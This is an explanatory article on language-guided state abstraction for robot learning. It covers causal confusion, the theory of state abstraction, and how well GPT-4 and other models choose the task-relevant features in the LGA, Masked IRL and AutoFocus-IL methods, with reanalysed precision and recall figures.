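# Using language models to decide which features a robot should ignore when it learns a task

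## Why demonstrations do not show a robot what matters

Imitation learning teaches a robot a task from recorded examples of the task done well, so the user does not have to write a program. Usually a person makes these recordings by steering the robot remotely or guiding its arm by hand. The recordings contain everything the robot's sensors picked up, but they do not mark which parts the person was responding to. Some methods try to fill this gap with a large language model. Before training, the designers use the model to identify which parts of the scene matter for the stated task, then hide the other parts from the robot or train it to ignore them.

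*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Spot, a legged robot with a gripper. An operator steers Spot to pick up an orange and bring it to a user. The recording fits "grab an object", "grab an orange" and "give the user an orange" equally well. These interpretations lead to different behavior only when the scene changes. If an apple lies where the orange was, a robot that learned "grab an object" takes the apple, while one that learned "grab an orange" looks for an orange. The paper's method, Language-Guided Abstraction (LGA), uses a language model to pick out the objects that matter for the request.

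### Learning actions and learning rewards

A *state* is a description of the robot's situation at one moment, such as a camera image or a list of measured positions. A *feature* is one describable element of that situation, such as an object, a colour, a position or a distance. An *action* is what the robot does next, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A *reward* function scores states, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time. The states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities that actions lead from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model for choosing actions over time. A *demonstration* is a sequence of states and the action the expert took in each.

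Behaviour cloning learns a policy by supervised prediction: given a state, predict what the expert did. Peng and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(s) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ a recorded state, $a$ the expert's action in it, and $\pi_\psi$ the policy with adjustable parameters $\psi$. Training adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the average squared distance between the policy's actions and the expert's over the recorded states. The formula has no term for features, so two policies that output the same actions on those states get the same loss, even if one responds to the orange and the other to the corner of the table where the orange lay.

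The language-conditioned form gives the policy the user's instruction $\ell$ as a further input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GCBC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(s,\ell) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

The instruction can determine what the task is if the training data pair many instructions with many scenes, because the policy has to learn from those pairs how words relate to pixels. If every demonstration carries the same instruction, $\ell$ is constant and adds no information, so the two losses give the same policy, as Peng and colleagues point out.

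Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function that best explains the demonstrated behaviour, and the robot then chooses actions to maximise that reward. This is meant to carry over to new situations better than copying someone's movements. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can have the same optimal policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that swings around a laptop while handing a person a mug of coffee. The path is consistent with a reward for staying close to the person, for keeping away from the laptop, for both, or for following curved paths.

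### The brake light

A learner that cannot tell these readings apart may pick one that relies on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the right action that holds in the training data but not in general. In the standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive by behaviour cloning. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road.

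The cause is an indicator light on the dashboard that comes on when the driver brakes. An expert who brakes for a pedestrian keeps braking for a while, so the light is already on in most recorded frames that show braking. The light is a far easier cue for predicting the expert's action than a pedestrian, who may be small, half hidden or in an odd posture. Model A therefore learns to brake when the light is on. When model A drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, but it brakes only when the light is on, so it never starts braking.

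De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though it is more commonly known as *causal confusion*, from their title. The learner relies on a feature that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. They attribute the correlation to the previous state and action, which affect both what the camera records now and what the expert does now. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) draws a slightly different causal diagram, in which the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light. In both accounts, the expert would act the same way if the light were removed.

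A harmless correlation can cause failure under *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The scene may change, with new objects on the table or a new colour of bowl, or the user may phrase the request in a way that the training data never contained; Peng and colleagues study these two causes. In the driving example, the robot itself causes the shift, because the expert's actions determined which states came next during training, while the learner's actions determine them in use. The usual safeguard, a test on recordings held back from training, does not reveal the problem because the expert produced those recordings too, so light and braking still occur together in them. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control tasks, where adding information to the input made policies worse although the error on held-out data stayed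 near zero.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy free of this fault. It divides the factors behind an observation into causal ones, which an optimal agent needs for its decision, and confounding ones, which are all the rest. A policy is robust if the distribution of its actions stays the same when someone changes the confounding factors and holds the causal ones fixed. For example, if the traffic light stays red while the brake light goes from on to off, the car should behave the same. The paper adds that a policy that always outputs the same action meets this definition but is useless, so a policy must also respond to the causal factors.

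### What a good abstraction keeps

A *state abstraction* is a function that maps the full state to a simpler one by dropping or merging details. The simplest kind is a *relevance mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which pixels or state variables to keep as relevant to the task. Any abstraction must keep whatever affects which action is right (sufficiency) and should keep little else (minimality).

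According to Peng and colleagues, the policy will not succeed if the abstraction lacks a feature the task needs, and learning needs more demonstrations if the abstraction includes surplus features. When a language model selects the features, the first failure is a *wrong exclusion* and the second a *wrong inclusion*. More demonstrations can reduce the harm from a wrong inclusion, but they cannot fix a wrong exclusion if the method deletes the needed feature from the input entirely.

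*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) formalizes sufficiency. An abstraction is a function $\phi$ from the original states to abstract ones, and it treats $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the same when $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$. The paper covers five kinds of abstraction, which differ in how much they must preserve. The most demanding preserves the full one-step model, which gives the reward and next state for every action. The least demanding requires only that all the states merged into one share an optimal action.

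This last condition fits the examples. Two street scenes that differ only in the brake light call for the same action, so $\phi$ may merge them, but it may not merge a scene with a pedestrian and one without. For the request "bring me a fruit", $\phi$ can ignore a change of tablecloth but must preserve the difference between an orange and a drill. The condition also satisfies minimality. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a result by Li and colleagues that grouping states by their optimal action gives the smallest abstract problem that preserves the optimal policy.

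An abstraction can keep enough information to express the best policy but not enough to find it, which matters for the difference between cloning and reward learning. Walsh, Li and Littman give a small example in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Their grid world has four variables: two coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The loosest condition keeps only X, because some optimal policy can choose every action from X. Yet a standard planning algorithm given only X finds a suboptimal policy. If the abstraction must also preserve the value of the best action, it keeps X and Y, and the algorithm finds an optimal policy.

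Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, explain how merging states can mislead a learner. Suppose one action gives a larger immediate reward but leads to the worse of two next states. If the abstraction has merged those two states, the learner can't tell them apart and chooses the action with the larger immediate reward.

Behaviour cloning mostly avoids this problem because it copies actions and never has to compare futures. It only requires that the expert acted alike in the states that the abstraction merges. If the expert sometimes went left around an obstacle and sometimes right in those states, the squared loss pulls the policy toward the average of the two, which may run straight into the obstacle. A robot that learns a reward must compare futures, because it chooses its path by adding up the reward along the way. For reward learning,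 it is therefore safer to choose features by what the reward depends on than by what the expert's movements happened to reveal.

Jong and Stone also show that a feature's relevance can depend on the other features and on the current state. They call a variable policy-irrelevant in a state if some optimal policy prescribes the same action there whatever the variable's value. If a variable that matters is duplicated, each copy is irrelevant as long as the other remains, but dropping both removes information the robot needs. A selector that judges features one at a time can therefore go wrong even if each judgement is correct. Relevance may also change in the middle of a task. In a simulated taxi problem they use, the passenger's destination does not affect the right move until the passenger is in the car, but a single mask for the whole trip has to keep it throughout.

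### Why more data rarely settle the choice

Li and colleagues' condition defines a good abstraction but does not explain how to find one. Checking whether two states share an optimal action requires knowing the optimal actions, which are what the robot is trying to learn. Can the demonstrations solve this problem?

The first obstacle is the number of possible masks. Hwang and colleagues describe their mug-handing scene with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of the robot's end effector (the tool at the tip of the arm), the table, the laptop and the person. Each number is either in the mask or out of it, so there are $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ possible masks. De Haan and colleagues face the same growth, with $2^n$ possible causal graphs for $n$ variables. A state of 19 numbers is also small compared with a single image from one of Spot's cameras, which has 480 by 640 pixels.

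The large number of candidate masks is a problem because demonstrations rule out very few of them. If the expert behaves consistently, demonstrations rule out a mask only when they contain two states that look identical through the mask but in which the expert acted differently. With continuous measurements, two states almost never look identical. For example, a single recording in which the gripper only rises cannot rule out even a mask that keeps only the gripper's height, because each height occurs once and a flexible enough network can learn the right action for each.

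Demonstrations are even less likely to rule out a mask that keeps too much. Suppose the user wants the arm to stay away from the laptop, and the positions of the end effector and the laptop take up six of the 19 numbers. Then $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ masks keep all six, and every one of them fits any set of demonstrations at least as well as the correct mask does. To tell the correct mask from the rest, the learner would need scenes in which the table, the person and the angle of the mug change independently of the laptop, often enough for it to notice that they make no difference. Someone who shows a robot a chore five times in one kitchen does not supply that variation. Hwang and colleagues also say that demonstrations are expensive and hard to collect in enough variety.

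Adding demonstrations does not make up for a lack of variety among them. In simulated tasks of packing batteries and hanging mugs, *CodeDiffuser* (2025) raised the number of demonstrations from 30 to 540 for two widely used imitation-learning algorithms. Success rates rose at first, but the gains shrank while the rates were still low, and in some cases the rates levelled off. The experiment is indirect evidence about irrelevant features, because the ambiguity was about which of several targets to act on. Still, it is evidence against the idea that enough demonstrations will make an ambiguous task clear.

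### Where the missing knowledge came from before

For a long time, engineers decided which features mattered. In 2005, Jong and Stone described the usual practice, in which the researcher builds a feature space rich enough to contain a solution but small enough to search. Classical inverse reinforcement learning also uses reward features that someone writes by hand. Hwang and colleagues warn that a poor choice of features can produce unsafe behaviour. Someone also has to write new features for each new task.

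The alternative was to learn from data which features are relevant, but this takes a lot of experience or supervision. Jong and Stone's method finds irrelevant variables by analysing tasks that the robot has already solved. They ran a learning algorithm 25 times for about 75,000 steps each, close to two million steps in all, to discover that the taxi can ignore the destination before pick-up in a world of just 500 states. IRL with deep networks learns from the raw state instead of hand-written features, but needs many demonstrations to avoid fitting spurious correlations. De Haan and colleagues let the learner test its causal hypotheses by asking the expert about selected states or by trying out policies in the world. This requires either an expert willing to answer the questions or a world where mistakes do little harm.

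Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the demonstrator's gaze as an additional signal. They recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving, and trained the policy's visual attention to match. They assume that experts do not look at irrelevant things, but concede that this assumption sometimes fails.

All of these approaches try to recover something that the demonstrator had in mind but the recording left out. Psychology gives some reason to believe that demonstrators do have this in mind. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person facing a task first builds a simplified version of it and then plans within that version. They score a simplified version by how well the resulting plan works in the real task, minus the number of elements in the version, so the score trades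 off sufficiency against minimality.

To test the idea, they had 161 participants steer a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, and asked afterwards how aware the participants had been of each obstacle. People tended to report noticing the obstacles that the model included in its reduced maze. A second set of mazes placed some crucial obstacles far from the best path, so that closeness to the route could not explain the result, and the model still predicted which obstacles people remembered. Memory is only indirect evidence of planning, and a maze in full view is much simpler than a kitchen. The experiments support the claim that people simplify in roughly this way, but they don't explain how people find a good simplification so fast. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) offer one possible answer, which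 is that people simulate a little way ahead and take in an object only when the simulation needs it.

Language-guided methods are based on the idea that if the person demonstrating a task already works with a simplified version of it, the easiest way to get that version may be to ask. The user says what matters and demonstrates how to act. The demonstration shows how fast to move and where to stop, which a request such as "Bring me a fruit" leaves out. The demonstration doesn't show whether it mattered that the object was an orange. The request makes clear that it did, provided the system can recognize an orange as a fruit, and the language model supplies that knowledge. The model also has to work out from those four words that the robot should ignore the table, the brushes and the drill, because the user doesn't list them.

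## How a language model selects the relevant features

LGA selects features before the policy trains. Peng and colleagues define it as a state abstraction that takes the instruction as a second input:

$$\hat{f}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{L} \to \hat{\mathcal{S}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of raw states, $\mathcal{L}$ the set of possible instructions and $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ the set of reduced states. The function has three steps. Textualisation turns the raw state into a list of features in words, $F$. Feature abstraction gives $F$ and the instruction to the language model, which keeps a subset $\hat{F}$. Instantiation turns $\hat{F}$ back into an observation that a policy can use. When Spot is asked for fruit, the first step produces a list with water at pixel (216, 307), an orange at (404, 296) and a drill at (173, 155). The second step keeps the orange, and the third produces an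 image in which only the orange remains.

The language model does only the middle step. It doesn't receive the picture and can only keep or drop entries already on the list. If the first step misses the orange or labels it a ball, the list will contain no orange for the model to select.

### Turning a scene into words

Most of LGA's experiments take place in VIMA, a simulated tabletop seen from above, where an arm moves, rotates or sweeps objects. The first step cannot fail there, because the simulator stores the outline and description of every object and LGA reads them directly. These experiments therefore test the selection without the errors that a camera would add.

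A real robot has to get the names from its cameras. On Spot, one model divides the image into regions and a second model captions each region. Most of the failures that Peng and colleagues saw on Spot came from bad captions.

A system can also correct its own list of objects. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model uses 25 frames spread over a demonstration to write a summary of the task and a list of objects that could appear. A separate detector searches every frame for those objects. When the model later selects the important ones, it can also flag that something important is missing, and the detector searches again with a longer list. This corrects some omissions, but only if the detector can recognize the missing object. With a real robot arm, the detector failed to find the gripper, so Gong and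 colleagues trained a second detector for it.

The entries of a state vector already have names, so they need no captions. In Masked IRL, the reward-learning method of Hwang and colleagues, the state vector has 19 numbers: three for the end effector's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the coordinates of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. These labels mean little by themselves. For example, "Carry the cup upright" depends mainly on one rotation entry, $R_{zx}$, which measures how well the end effector's x-axis lines up with the vertical. The prompt therefore explains that this axis points upward from the grasped object and that the world's z-axis points up.

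The vector is exact, but it contains only the features that its engineers chose to include. It has no entry for how full the mug is, so the model can't take that into account even if the instruction mentions spilling. *Agent²* (2025) gives some of this design work to a language model, which reads the code of a simulated environment and refines the list of variables that the learner observes. The language model may drop some variables and combine others.

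### What a list of objects leaves out

Including relations between objects makes a list of features grow quickly. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and each pair has a distance, a direction and perhaps a contact. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that LGA assumes a segmentation model can outline each feature and words can express it, and they give relative position as an example that may not fit.

The list of relevant features often does not need to include relations between objects. If the robot must keep a mug away from a laptop, the selector can keep the positions of both, and the learner can work out the distance. A relation is harder to leave out when it determines which object the user means. For "bring me the cup to the left of the laptop", a list of object types and colours cannot distinguish two identical cups, so the selector either keeps both or drops both.

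The relevant features can change during a task, as in the taxi problem, so a fixed list keeps some features when they do not matter. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that the object a policy should look at depends on the phase of the manipulation and, in harder tasks, also on a condition that the robot must infer. In one of the paper's tasks, where an instrument should go depends on its state.

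Gong and colleagues solve part of this problem by cutting each demonstration wherever an object enters or leaves the view. The vision-language model makes a new selection at the first frame of each piece, so it can ignore a pedestrian on the pavement in one piece and keep a pedestrian on the road in another. But if a pedestrian steps onto the crossing while the same objects stay in view, no new piece begins and the old selection stays in use. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that current vision-language models perceive motion poorly.

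Some relevant facts are missing from the current image. For example, a robot that must shake a bottle three times needs to know how many times it has already shaken it. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system that, before the robot moves, uses the instruction to list the relations, event counts and ordered steps that may matter later. Perception tools then fill in the values as the task proceeds, so the language model never has to guess them.

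*ExoPredicator* (2025) reverses LGA's division of labour. A language model looks at recorded trajectories and proposes predicates, which are short Python programs that test whether some fact holds in the robot's raw input. A search then chooses among them, using a score that favours small subsets that explain the recorded data. The preference for fewer predicates matters because demonstrations seldom rule out a list that is too long. Fully scoring each subset would require learning a new causal model every time. To reduce computation, the system learns one model with all the predicates and reuses it.

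### The questions GPT-4 answers

LGA keeps its list simple. Every object in VIMA has one type, such as a bowl or the letter A, and one colour or texture, such as red or wooden. The paper counts 29 types and 81 textures. GPT-4 first receives a description of the environment with both lists. Then, for each candidate, it receives the user's command and the question whether "the target object" could have that type or texture. It reasons step by step and finishes with yes or no. One instruction takes 29 + 81 = 110 questions. (The list printed in the appendix has 83 textures, which would make it 112.)

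Asking the model about each feature separately keeps the job manageable, since 110 features have $2^{110}$ possible subsets. Evidence from outside robotics also suggests that a language model can judge features one at a time from little more than their names. *LLM-Select* (2024) had models choose input variables for ordinary prediction problems. GPT-4 selected well even when it scored one variable at a time and received no further context about the data. *LLM-Select* calls this counterintuitive, because two datasets can share all their variable names and still have very different statistics.

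The answer format limits what LGA can express. GPT-4's answers form a list of object types and a list of textures, and an object counts as relevant if its type and texture are both listed. For "bring me the red heart or the blue star", the types would be heart and star, and the textures would be red and blue. A blue heart would therefore also count as relevant, even though GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

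GPT-4 also answers without seeing the particular scene. In the user study, one instruction was to bring a letter and, if there were several, the one that comes earliest in the alphabet. GPT-4 accepted A, E, G, M, R and T but wrongly rejected V, the last letter in the set. If V is the only letter in a scene, it is the one the user wants. Even with a correct list, the policy would still have to learn to choose A over M when a scene contains both, because both would be on the list.

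### How obstacles get in

Asking whether an object could be the target works for "bring me the heart" but less well for "sweep the block without touching the pan". The target in the second task is the block, so the literal answer to "could the target object be a pan?" is no, and the mask would then hide the pan that the arm must avoid.

Peng and colleagues clearly intend to keep the pan in the feature set for sweeping. They describe this set as covering both the target and the object to avoid, and their reference list for the instruction contains the pan and four kinds of block. But their appendix includes no separate question about obstacles. They say they generated obstacles by the same process as targets, which suggests a second round of questions. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have taken the question to include obstacles, since the opening description uses the broader term "task-relevant objects".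 The printed answers cover only fetching tasks, so they do not show which of these happened.

Other systems word the question so that obstacles count as relevant. Hwang and colleagues ask whether the robot needs to pay attention to each of the 19 entries, and the model answers for all of them in one reply. A laptop that the robot should avoid clearly qualifies. Gong and colleagues show their model a frame, the expert's action in it and the task summary, and ask which objects were important for deciding on that action. This wording can include a pedestrian who is the reason for braking, even though the pedestrian is not a target. Their recordings come without instructions, so the model also needs the summary to determine whether a carrot on the table is the object to pick up or is just lying next to a tomato that someone wants diced.

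A language model can select the relevant features without an instruction. *Relevance-driven Decision Making for Safer and More Efficient Human Robot Collaboration* (2024) tells a language model which objects are in a kitchen and which ones a person has already picked up. The model predicts what the person is trying to do and which objects will matter next.

Some recent systems skip the candidate list and take the relevant objects from the command. In *ResCue* (2026), a language model extracts a description of the target, and a segmentation model finds the matching pixels. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed procedure instead of a language model to extract the target and the destination from the command. For "put spoon on towel", the system keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot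 visible.

Using a parser takes less work than asking 110 questions, and it works if the user names the objects. If the user asks for "something to drink water out of", the parser can only pass the phrase along, and the segmentation model would have to identify what a person can drink from. LGA uses the language model for this instead because it is better suited to the task.

### Turning the selection back into an observation

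A policy network that takes an image as input cannot use a list of words, so the third step builds an image from the list. In the simulator, LGA sets every pixel of a relevant object to one and every other pixel to zero, which leaves only silhouettes. Texture helps determine which objects are included, but the image does not show it, so the policy cannot distinguish a red heart from a blue heart of the same shape.

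The mask also gives a target and an obstacle the same value, so in the sweeping task the policy has to tell the block from the pan by shape. Peng and colleagues suggest that future versions could use graded maps that highlight areas to avoid. They also describe a more cautious variant that gives the policy the original image along with the mask. *ResCue* also keeps the colour image with its mask. Masked IRL needs no conversion, because its mask already has one entry for each number in the state.

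In LGA's simulated experiments, Peng and colleagues also draw the target objects for the training scenes from the selected list, each with equal probability. If GPT-4 wrongly excludes a texture, the policy never trains on a target with that texture. The test scenes come from reference lists that three of the researchers wrote by hand.

### Checking GPT-4's lists

The appendix contains both GPT-4's answers and the reference lists. For "bring me a vowel with multiple colors on it", GPT-4 chose the right object types, the letters A and E, but made mistakes with the textures. It accepted plain yellow, dark yellow and dark green, which have one colour each. It rejected tiles, plastic, three of the ten swirls and yellow paisley, which are all on the reference list.

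Two measures separate these errors. *Precision* is the share of the selected features that belong on the list, and *recall* is the share of the features belonging on the list that the model selected. Wrong inclusions lower precision and wrong exclusions lower recall. GPT-4 chose 59 textures, the reference list has 62, and 56 appear on both:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{56}{59} \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{56}{62} \approx 0.90$$

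A selector that keeps all 83 printed textures would have perfect recall and a precision of 62/83, or 0.75. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4 removed most of the surplus textures but also dropped six of the 62 it should have kept. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how the learner uses the list. If the method deletes everything that isn't on the list, the six missing textures are the more serious error.

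The same count for other instructions gives less even results.

| Instruction | Features compared | GPT-4's list | Reference list | On both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel with multiple colours | Textures | 59 | 62 | 56 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Consonant with a warm colour | Textures | 22 | 48 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Red heart | Textures | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Something to drink water out of | Object types | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

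The row for consonants uses a corrected reference list. The printed list includes dark red but not red, and dark red stripes but not red stripes, which appears to be a mistake, so the table adds the plain warm colours and stripes. Without this correction, precision falls to 0.73 and recall stays almost the same, at 0.43. With either list, GPT-4 missed more than half of the warm textures, including brick, magma, tiger and most of the two-colour patterns that contain red or yellow.

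The reference lists have other flaws. For the same instruction, one version of the paper leaves out the letter T, which GPT-4 correctly included as a consonant, though the version published at the ICLR conference lists it. The list for "red heart" accepts a dark red swirl but not a red swirl, so GPT-4's only apparent mistake there is probably an error in the list. The researchers' list also implies that people drink water out of a pan, which is debatable and which GPT-4 denied. The scores measure agreement with three researchers, who were sometimes careless or had an unusual view.

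Some errors come from textualisation. GPT-4 had only the word "plastic", which doesn't indicate that the simulator's plastic texture has several colours. A vision-language model with a picture of the texture could have detected them. Textualisation doesn't explain the consonant errors, because GPT-4 rejected a red and green stripe even though knowing the word "red" is enough to accept it.

Other selectors keep too many features. When the instructions were clear, Hwang and colleagues' model had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.79, so it kept every relevant feature and some irrelevant ones.

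### People who correct the model's list

Peng and colleagues also tested LGA-HILL, a version with a human in the loop. GPT-4 fills in the lists, and a person adds or removes entries before training begins. They compared this with having people make the whole selection themselves.

Eighteen people from the MIT community, aged 22 to 44, took part in person. Each did the tasks under both conditions, and half started with the manual one. In the manual condition, they typed or pasted the relevant types and textures into a file. In the other condition, the file already contained GPT-4's answers, which they could accept or change. Participants saw pictures of all the features, but GPT-4 did not.

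Correcting GPT-4's list took people significantly less time than writing one themselves. The paper charts the average seconds per task and reports p < 0.001 from a paired t-test, which compares each person's two times. If the two conditions took equally long on average, a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. The trained policies did about equally well with GPT-4's original lists and with the corrected ones.

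How much work GPT-4 saves depends on the form people had to fill in. "Bring me the heart" allows any texture, so a participant in the manual condition had to copy in the entire texture list. A button marked "all" would have removed much of that work. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 saves people a lot of typing, but it provides less evidence of how much thinking GPT-4 saves them.

The results also don't include how many of GPT-4's mistakes the participants caught. A wrong inclusion is easy to notice, because "yellow" stands out in a list of multicoloured textures, but to notice a wrong exclusion, a reviewer has to compare the list with everything that is not on it. A quick check is therefore likely to miss wrong exclusions, which do the most damage under a hard mask. People make this mistake without a model too. The researchers gave participants a worked example for a polka-dot geometric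 shape that lists 20 two-colour polka-dot textures but omits the one called simply "polka dot".

Peng and colleagues recommend the human check mainly for high-stakes decisions and personal preferences. In those cases, showing the reviewer the rejected features might be more useful than showing the accepted ones.

### Whether the model would choose the same list again

GPT-4's consonant list looks unstable. It accepts dark red stripes when the second colour is yellow, green or blue, but rejects them when it is purple. It accepts a dark yellow and purple stripe but rejects a yellow and purple one. No rule about warm colours produces this pattern. GPT-4 answered each question separately, so nothing made its answers consistent.

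Most direct measurements of how language models select features come from outside robotics. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had six language models repeatedly choose the five personal attributes that best predict the answer to a survey question. Larger models chose more consistently, but Llama3.3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, put the same attribute first in only 58% of runs, though for some questions the figure passed 80%. These results probably overstate the problem of inconsistency for robots. Several attributes may predict an opinion almost equally well, so their order can change without much harm, whereas a robot may need to know something with a definite answer, such as whether an orange is a fruit.

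In robot learning, Hwang and colleagues repeated their mask predictions five times. With clear instructions, recall was perfect in every run and precision varied little. This is encouraging, but the task had only 19 entries and the prompt gave detailed advice about its geometry. Peng and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Gong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL. None of the three papers compares different models' selections or tests how selections change when the user rephrases the instruction. Newer models would probably do better on the consonant list, but someone would have to rerun the test to confirm this.

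Small error rates matter when the model must answer many separate questions. If it answers each of 110 questions correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is correct is $0.99^{110}$, or about 33%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 97%, but would require 330 questions. Repetition reduces only random errors, so it wouldn't help if the model always assumed that plastic has a single colour.

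Designers can also choose whether a failed answer leaves the robot with too many features or too few. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026), which deals with ordinary data tables, the software deletes any feature name the model invented. If no valid answer remains, it keeps every feature. A robot that used this rule would sometimes train with too many distractors, but that is a milder failure than ignoring a feature it needs. The rule would not correct a well-formed answer that leaves out the pan.

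## Training a policy on the reduced state

Once GPT-4 has selected the relevant object types and textures, LGA builds a mask from them and trains the policy on it. In the simulator, building the mask takes only a lookup. Let $T$ be the set of selected types, $C$ the set of selected textures and $o(p)$ the object at pixel $p$. The mask at that pixel is

$$\hat{s}(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{type}(o(p)) \in T \text{ and } \mathrm{texture}(o(p)) \in C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

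For "bring me the heart", $T$ contains only hearts and $C$ contains every texture. A heart of any colour becomes a white shape on a black background, and everything else, including the table, disappears. In a shorter and apparently earlier version of their paper, Peng and colleagues report that the simulator's images are 80 by 80 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 19,200 numbers. The mask has 6,400 numbers, each zero or one.

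The policy is a convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images. It passes the mask through three layers and outputs an action. In the fetching tasks, one action covers the whole movement by giving the points where the arm grasps and releases the object. Peng and colleagues place the target in one of four preset locations, so the network mainly has to learn to reach for the white shape. A short hand-written program could find the grasp point by averaging the coordinates of the white pixels. The demonstrations matter more for what the mask can't show, such as how far to turn an object. The paper doesn't compare LGA with such a program, so it is hard to tell how much the trained network adds to the mask.

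### How the policy follows an instruction it never sees

LGA's loss is the behaviour-cloning loss with the abstraction function $\hat{f}$ placed in front of the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LGA} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(\hat{f}(s,\ell)) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

In the language-conditioned loss, the policy took the instruction $\ell$ as input. Here $\hat{f}$ takes the instruction, and the policy receives only the mask that $\hat{f}$ outputs. Training updates the policy's parameters $\psi$ but not $\hat{f}$, so more training can't correct a mistake in GPT-4's list.

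Suppose the training scenes contain either a tomato or an apple, with the matching instruction. Every mask then shows one white shape, and the expert always fetches the object it marks. Later the table holds an apple and a drill, and the user asks for "a fruit", a word that appeared in no training instruction. GPT-4 accepts the apple and rejects the drill, so the mask again shows one white shape. GPT-4 has done all the generalising from "apple" to "fruit", so the policy receives the kind of input it was trained on and fetches the apple.

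This design also means that the policy acts identically on any two instructions that produce the same mask. "Turn the bowl by 45 degrees" and "turn the bowl by 90 degrees" both select the bowl, so no single LGA policy can follow both. An LGA policy can apply the same action to different objects, but a robot with several skills would need a policy for each and some way to choose between them. Even the policies that Peng and colleagues train on several instructions learn one kind of action each, such as picking up or rotating.

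Peng and colleagues name a 2018 method by Misra and others as the closest earlier work to LGA. It uses an instruction and an image to predict a mask of the goal location, which shows the robot where to go. LGA's mask instead marks objects, and the policy learns from demonstrations what to do with them.

### What each policy receives

Two variants of LGA change the policy's input. LGA-S receives the original colour image as well as the mask, to test the effect of keeping the image. It processes the two with separate convolutional networks and joins the results. LGA-L receives only a numerical encoding of the text that names the selected features.

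There are also two baselines that do not select features, both forms of goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC), the language-conditioned method described earlier. GCBC-DART receives the colour image and an encoding of the user's instruction. DART adds random noise to demonstrations so that the learner sees a wider range of situations, and Peng and colleagues made five noisy copies of each demonstration. GCBC-SEG receives the colour image and the simulator's segmentation, which outlines the objects without indicating which ones matter.

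| Policy | Colour image | Mask or outlines | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGA, as in the main text | No | Mask of relevant objects | None |
| LGA-S | Yes | Mask of relevant objects | None |
| LGA-L | No | None | Selected features |
| GCBC-DART | Yes | None | User's instruction |
| GCBC-SEG | Yes | Object outlines | Not clearly stated |

LGA-L is a weak comparison. The selected features are types and textures, with no positions, so a policy that receives only their names cannot determine which of the four locations holds the heart and would be right about one time in four. Peng and colleagues found that LGA-L did worse than the versions with a mask and explain that even a masked observation ties the relevant information to the scene. That is true, but poor performance is unsurprising from a policy that receives no image. A policy with the colour image and the names of the selected features would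 have been more informative. It would have had the information from GPT-4 without the mask, so its results could have shown which of the two helps.

### Whether LGA also sees the original image

The main text and the appendix give conflicting descriptions of LGA's input. In the main text, the policy learns from the mask alone, and the loss above fits that description. In the appendix, LGA processes "both the state and the state abstraction" through two convolutional networks, which is the design of LGA-S.

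The appendix sentence is probably left over from the shorter version of the paper. It appears there word for word, and in that version Peng and colleagues did train LGA on both inputs and wrote the loss accordingly. The published appendix also describes an action as four numbers, which is enough for the grasp and release points in the shorter version's tasks but not for the rotations that the published version adds. The main text also fits the experiments better, since LGA and LGA-S would otherwise be the same network. On the other hand, someone did revise this part of the appendix, raising the limit on training from 300 passes through the data to 750.

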